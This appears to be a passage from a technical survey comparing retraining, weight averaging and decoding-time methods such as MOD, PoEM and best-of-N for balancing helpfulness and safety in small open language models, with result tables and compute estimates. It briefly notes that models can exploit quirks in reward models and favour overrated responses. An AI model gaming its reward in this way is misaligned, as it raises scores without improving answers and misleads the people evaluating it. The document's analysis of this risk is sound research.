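Most results for retraining, weight averaging and decoding-time alignment do not show which method best balances helpfulness and safety, because each team used its own models, data and scores. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 compared methods from different families on the same task, but only on open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

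### Combined predictions, averaged weights and retraining

Shi and colleagues tested all three families in 2024, using their Llama 2 7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For each pair of goals, they compared three methods on a test set of 2,000 prompts: MOD, which multiplies the specialists' predictions; rewarded soups, which average the specialists' weights; and reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the two rewards.

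MOD did better than averaging for every pair of goals. The paper reports that it did worse than retraining for only one pair, harmlessness and humour. On a separate task, summarising Reddit posts, MOD generally did better than both alternatives.

That last result is surprising because MOD only approximates the policy that weighted-sum retraining aims for. The retrained models may have stopped short of their optimum, since each training run had only 100 batches. MOD may also have moved further from the reference model, which can raise the reward but would also increase the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues could not measure this distance because MOD picks the top token instead of sampling.

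The paper's best-known figure is MOD's 12.8% improvement over weight averaging in a test that weighted all three goals equally. MOD scored 0.44 on average, and weight averaging scored 0.39. The percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would leave the gap unchanged but reduce the improvement to 3.6%. Choosing one of the three specialists at random for each request would score 0.41, which is only slightly worse than MOD and slightly better than weight averaging.

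The scores for each goal are more informative.

| Method | Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Equal | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| MOD | Equal | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| MOD | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

At all ten weightings tested, averaging produced more helpful responses, while MOD produced more harmless and more humorous ones. MOD had the higher weighted total at seven of the ten weightings. At the other three, helpfulness had a weight of at least 0.4.

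The same weights therefore lead to different balances under the two methods, so it is fairer to compare them where they score equally on one goal. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, MOD was exactly as helpful as the equal average, much more humorous and slightly less harmless. Other weights might trade some of that humour for harmlessness. The reward models that scored these responses were also used to train the specialists, so exploiting any quirks in those models would raise the scores without improving the responses.

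In another experiment, which covered only helpfulness and safety, Shi and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on preference pairs from BeaverTails and tested it on 200 prompts. MOD generally did better than weight averaging but slightly worse than MODPO, which retrains the model for each weighting. Their test with 13B models included neither averaging nor retraining.

### How closely specialists can imitate a retrained model

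Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured the gap between combined predictions and retraining more directly by training a model on each mixed reward and checking how well a combination of specialists reproduced that model. PoEM uses the same basic rule as MOD, but can use a small set of scored responses to estimate how much weight to give each specialist.

In one experiment, the team trained Qwen3 0.6B specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness. About half of the training prompts were harmful requests. By combining these specialists, the team tried to reproduce models trained on 25/75, 50/50 and 75/25 mixtures of the two rewards. In the median case, the combination's gain in reward differed from the retrained model's by 7% or 22%, depending on how the team set the weights.

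Models with similar rewards can still behave differently. At all three weightings, the combination was closer to the retrained model than the reference model was, but its median KL divergence from the retrained model was still 58% of the reference model's.

Retraining does not reproduce its own results exactly either. On nine mixtures of simple rewards, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, the team repeated the training with a different random seed. The second run had the same median error as PoEM, although it was closer on six of the nine mixtures.

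The specialists' training method also affects how strongly their predictions combine. The scale of the reward has little effect on DPO or on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to each prompt. A model trained on a mixed reward therefore moves about as far from the reference model as a specialist does. But if two specialists have learned unrelated changes, averaging their log-probabilities gives a change only about 71% as large as either one. Multiplying the averaged change by 1.41 restores its size. With this kind of correction, PoEM typically recovered 83–100% of the retrained models' gains on the simple rewards.

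The team also examined the error from combining predictions one token at a time, which Chan and colleagues had found could be large. For three mixed rewards, they reweighted the responses to match the product of whole-response probabilities. This changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations and moved the result slightly further from the retrained model. This error may therefore matter less when the specialists are trained from the same model, though the test did not include a safety reward.

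### Mixing the data or merging the models

A developer with several datasets can train one model on all the data, or train a specialist on each dataset and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared these options using DPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the goals their labels covered, trained a specialist on each group, and merged the specialists in 13 ways. They also trained models on three mixtures of the same data. The best mixture came from Hummer, which measures how much preference datasets conflict.

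The overall figure is the average percentage gain in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original chat model. The table also shows scores from two of the tests used to calculate it. Salad-Bench measures safety, and a higher OR-Bench score means fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

| Model and method | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
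| Llama, best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.16% |
| Llama, plain averaging | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.39% |
| Llama, best merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 14.97% |
| Mistral, original | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Mistral, best data mixture | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.53% |
| Mistral, plain averaging | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.04% |
| Mistral, best merge | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.36% |

RESM, the team's own method, produced the best merge on both models. It is a singular-value method that adjusts how many patterns it keeps in each layer and how much weight it gives each specialist.

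The harmlessness figure for Llama is misleading because it averages Salad-Bench and OR-Bench. Yang and colleagues report that RESM improved harmlessness by 34.7%, but its safety score fell slightly. The whole gain came from answering more harmless prompts, which most researchers would count as helpfulness. If Salad-Bench alone measured harmlessness, the overall gains would be about 3.0% for RESM and 2.5% for the best mixture. The helpfulness figure mostly reflects mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so it barely measures willingness to answer.

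On Llama, the mixture was safer, but RESM refused fewer harmless prompts. On Mistral, RESM did better on both measures, so that result is stronger evidence for merging even though the gain was smaller.

Merging also had more chances to do well, because the comparison takes the best of 13 merges but the best of only three mixtures. Plain averaging did worse than the best mixture on both models. By the reported figures, only RESM and one other method based on singular values beat the best mixture on both models. Some reported averages do not match the individual test scores. Recalculating from those scores gives the best mixture on Llama a gain of about 8.8%, which is still less than RESM's.

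Merging can also protect abilities that one dataset would damage. One specialist learned only from the two datasets with labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. On Llama, it gained 9.68% overall, almost as much as the best mixture. On Mistral, the same training cut honesty from 62.2 to 50.6, but RESM, which included that specialist in its merge, scored 61.5.

Merging saved little training in this experiment because the five specialists together learned from the same ten datasets as the mixed models. Merging does save training when the developer later wants a different balance and can reuse the specialists.

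### Retraining or steering a frozen model

Chittepu and colleagues compared retraining with steering when they tested LARA, which uses a limit on average cost to set the penalty for harm. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B on the Alpaca instructions and trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They compared Safe RLHF, SafeDPO, best-of-20 and token-level guidance on 1,024 test prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen.

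For Llama, Safe RLHF gave the best balance according to both GPT-4o-mini and a separate pair of reward and cost models. The separate models rated best-of-20 with LARA's harm penalty of 0.6 more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equally. When best-of-20 had no harm penalty, the separate models rated its responses highly harmful. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 2.0 made the responses less helpful and only marginally safer.

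All three versions of token-level guidance the team tried made responses safer but less helpful than those of the unsteered model, according to the separate models. GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding, which predicts how the finished response will score, much more favourably. The team used only one guidance strength, and weaker guidance might have preserved more helpfulness.

Choosing among a frozen model's answers could reduce harm only so far. The table shows best-of-20's average cost for Llama, where lower is safer.

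| Penalty for harm | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.50 |
| 0.6 | −4.13 |
| 1.7 | −4.38 |
| 17.4 | −4.52 |

LARA found no penalty that met a limit of −5. Retraining can change the probabilities of answers much more than best-of-20, which cannot make a very rare safe answer common.

Keeping the language model frozen also did not eliminate training, because the reward and cost models each needed a training run on two A100 processors. The team used the same number of processors for SafeDPO, which needs neither model. A developer without suitable reward and cost models might therefore have to do more training for best-of-20 than for SafeDPO. The team also tried LARA on an 8B model, but only to check that the penalty met the cost limit.

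### What eleven balances cost

The three families differ most in compute when a developer wants to offer several balances between helpfulness and safety. Suppose there are two goals and eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, each reinforcement learning run used three workers for 18 hours, or 54 GPU-hours if each worker had one GPU. The table uses that figure and leaves out the compute needed to train reward models.

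| Method | Training runs | GPU-hours | Models to store | Computation for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a weighted sum | 11 | 594 | 11 | One model |
| Weight averaging | 2 | 108 | 2 specialists | One merged model |
| MOD | 2 | 108 | 2 specialists | Two models for every token |
| Best-of-N | 0 | 0 | 1, plus reward and cost models | N responses, each scored for both goals |

DPO used much less compute, about 6 GPU-hours per run, so eleven runs would take 66 GPU-hours and two would take 12. For a developer who needs only one balance, retraining takes a single run, while averaging and MOD still need two. Three goals with the same steps of 0.1 give 66 weightings, so retraining for all of them would take 66 runs, compared with three for averaging or MOD.

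Best-of-N avoids retraining the model but uses more computation for every answer. To compare it roughly with DPO, suppose that generating or reading a token takes one unit of computation, training on it takes three, and DPO needs one more per token for the reference model. A DPO run on 10,000 pairs of 300-token responses takes 24 million units. For each request, best-of-20 generates 19 extra responses and scores all 20 with two models, which adds 17,700 units if those models are as large as the main one.

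At that rate, the extra computation for best-of-N equals that of the DPO run after about 1,400 requests, and that of eleven runs after about 15,000. In tests by Shi and colleagues, reinforcement learning took nine times as much processor time as DPO, which would make both figures nine times as high. Best-of-N therefore takes little computation to try out a balance or serve a small number of users, but retraining or averaging takes far less in the long run for an assistant with millions of users.

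The table also leaves out safety testing. A developer has to test all eleven balances whichever method produces them, and for a small model the testing could take longer than the training.

### Training a model for best-of-N

Developers can also combine the families. Training on a weighted sum may leave best-of-N with little to choose from, because the model learns to give similar compromise answers. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) instead train the model for the score it will get after selection.

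In an illustrative example, each answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user wants a number near 0 and has the reward 1 − y², while another wants a number near 1 and has the reward 1 − (1 − y)². Without a KL penalty, training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5, so each user gets a reward of 0.75 however many samples are drawn.

With selection, a model that spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1 does better than the compromise. If the program draws two answers and returns the one that suits the user better, each user gets an average reward of 0.83. For best-of-4, the best policy puts more probability near the two ends, and each user gets about 0.95. Without selection, the evenly spread policy gives each user only 0.67, which is less than the compromise gives.

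To train a language model this way, the team changed the rewards in GRPO. An extra point of reward on a goal is worth

N · C^(N−1)

where C is the share of sampled responses that score no higher on that goal. For best-of-4, an extra point is worth 4 for the top response, 0.5 for one at the median and about 0.06 for one at the bottom quarter. The model therefore learns to produce some responses that are excellent on one goal, even if they do badly on the other.

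The team trained Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with this method and evaluated it on 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's data, using larger reward models than those used in training to score the responses. The method reached a better Pareto front than standard training when combined with best-of-4, but without it the method did not beat standard training, as the numerical example would suggest.

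The method measures helpfulness on the response with the highest helpfulness score, and harmlessness on the one with the highest harmlessness score. This creates a safety risk because no single response has to do well on both.

In the cleaning example, suppose a model gives the safety explanation, B, half the time and the recipe, C, the other half. Choosing the most helpful of four responses gives an average helpfulness of 1.94, and choosing the safest gives an average cost of 0.125. With equal weights, this model scores higher on the training objective than one that always gives B, which has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0. Without selection, however, it still gives the recipe half the time, so a developer would need to select every answer with a score that combines both goals. With best-of-4 and LARA's penalty, as in the earlier example, the recipe would make up about 6% of answers.

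Specialists can also help a developer decide what to retrain for. The developer could train two specialists, combine their predictions to try all eleven weightings, and then retrain one model at the best weighting. This takes three training runs instead of eleven, and the final model runs at normal speed. Hamidieh and colleagues propose using PoEM to preview weightings in this way. They also suggest training a single model to imitate the combination, much as Son and colleagues did with RMOD.

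A preview may still miss dangerous behaviour. Retraining could teach the model to favour a rare response that the reward model overrates, and that response may not appear in the small sample PoEM uses to set its weights. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether PoEM can predict such failures, so the developer would still have to test the retrained model for safety.
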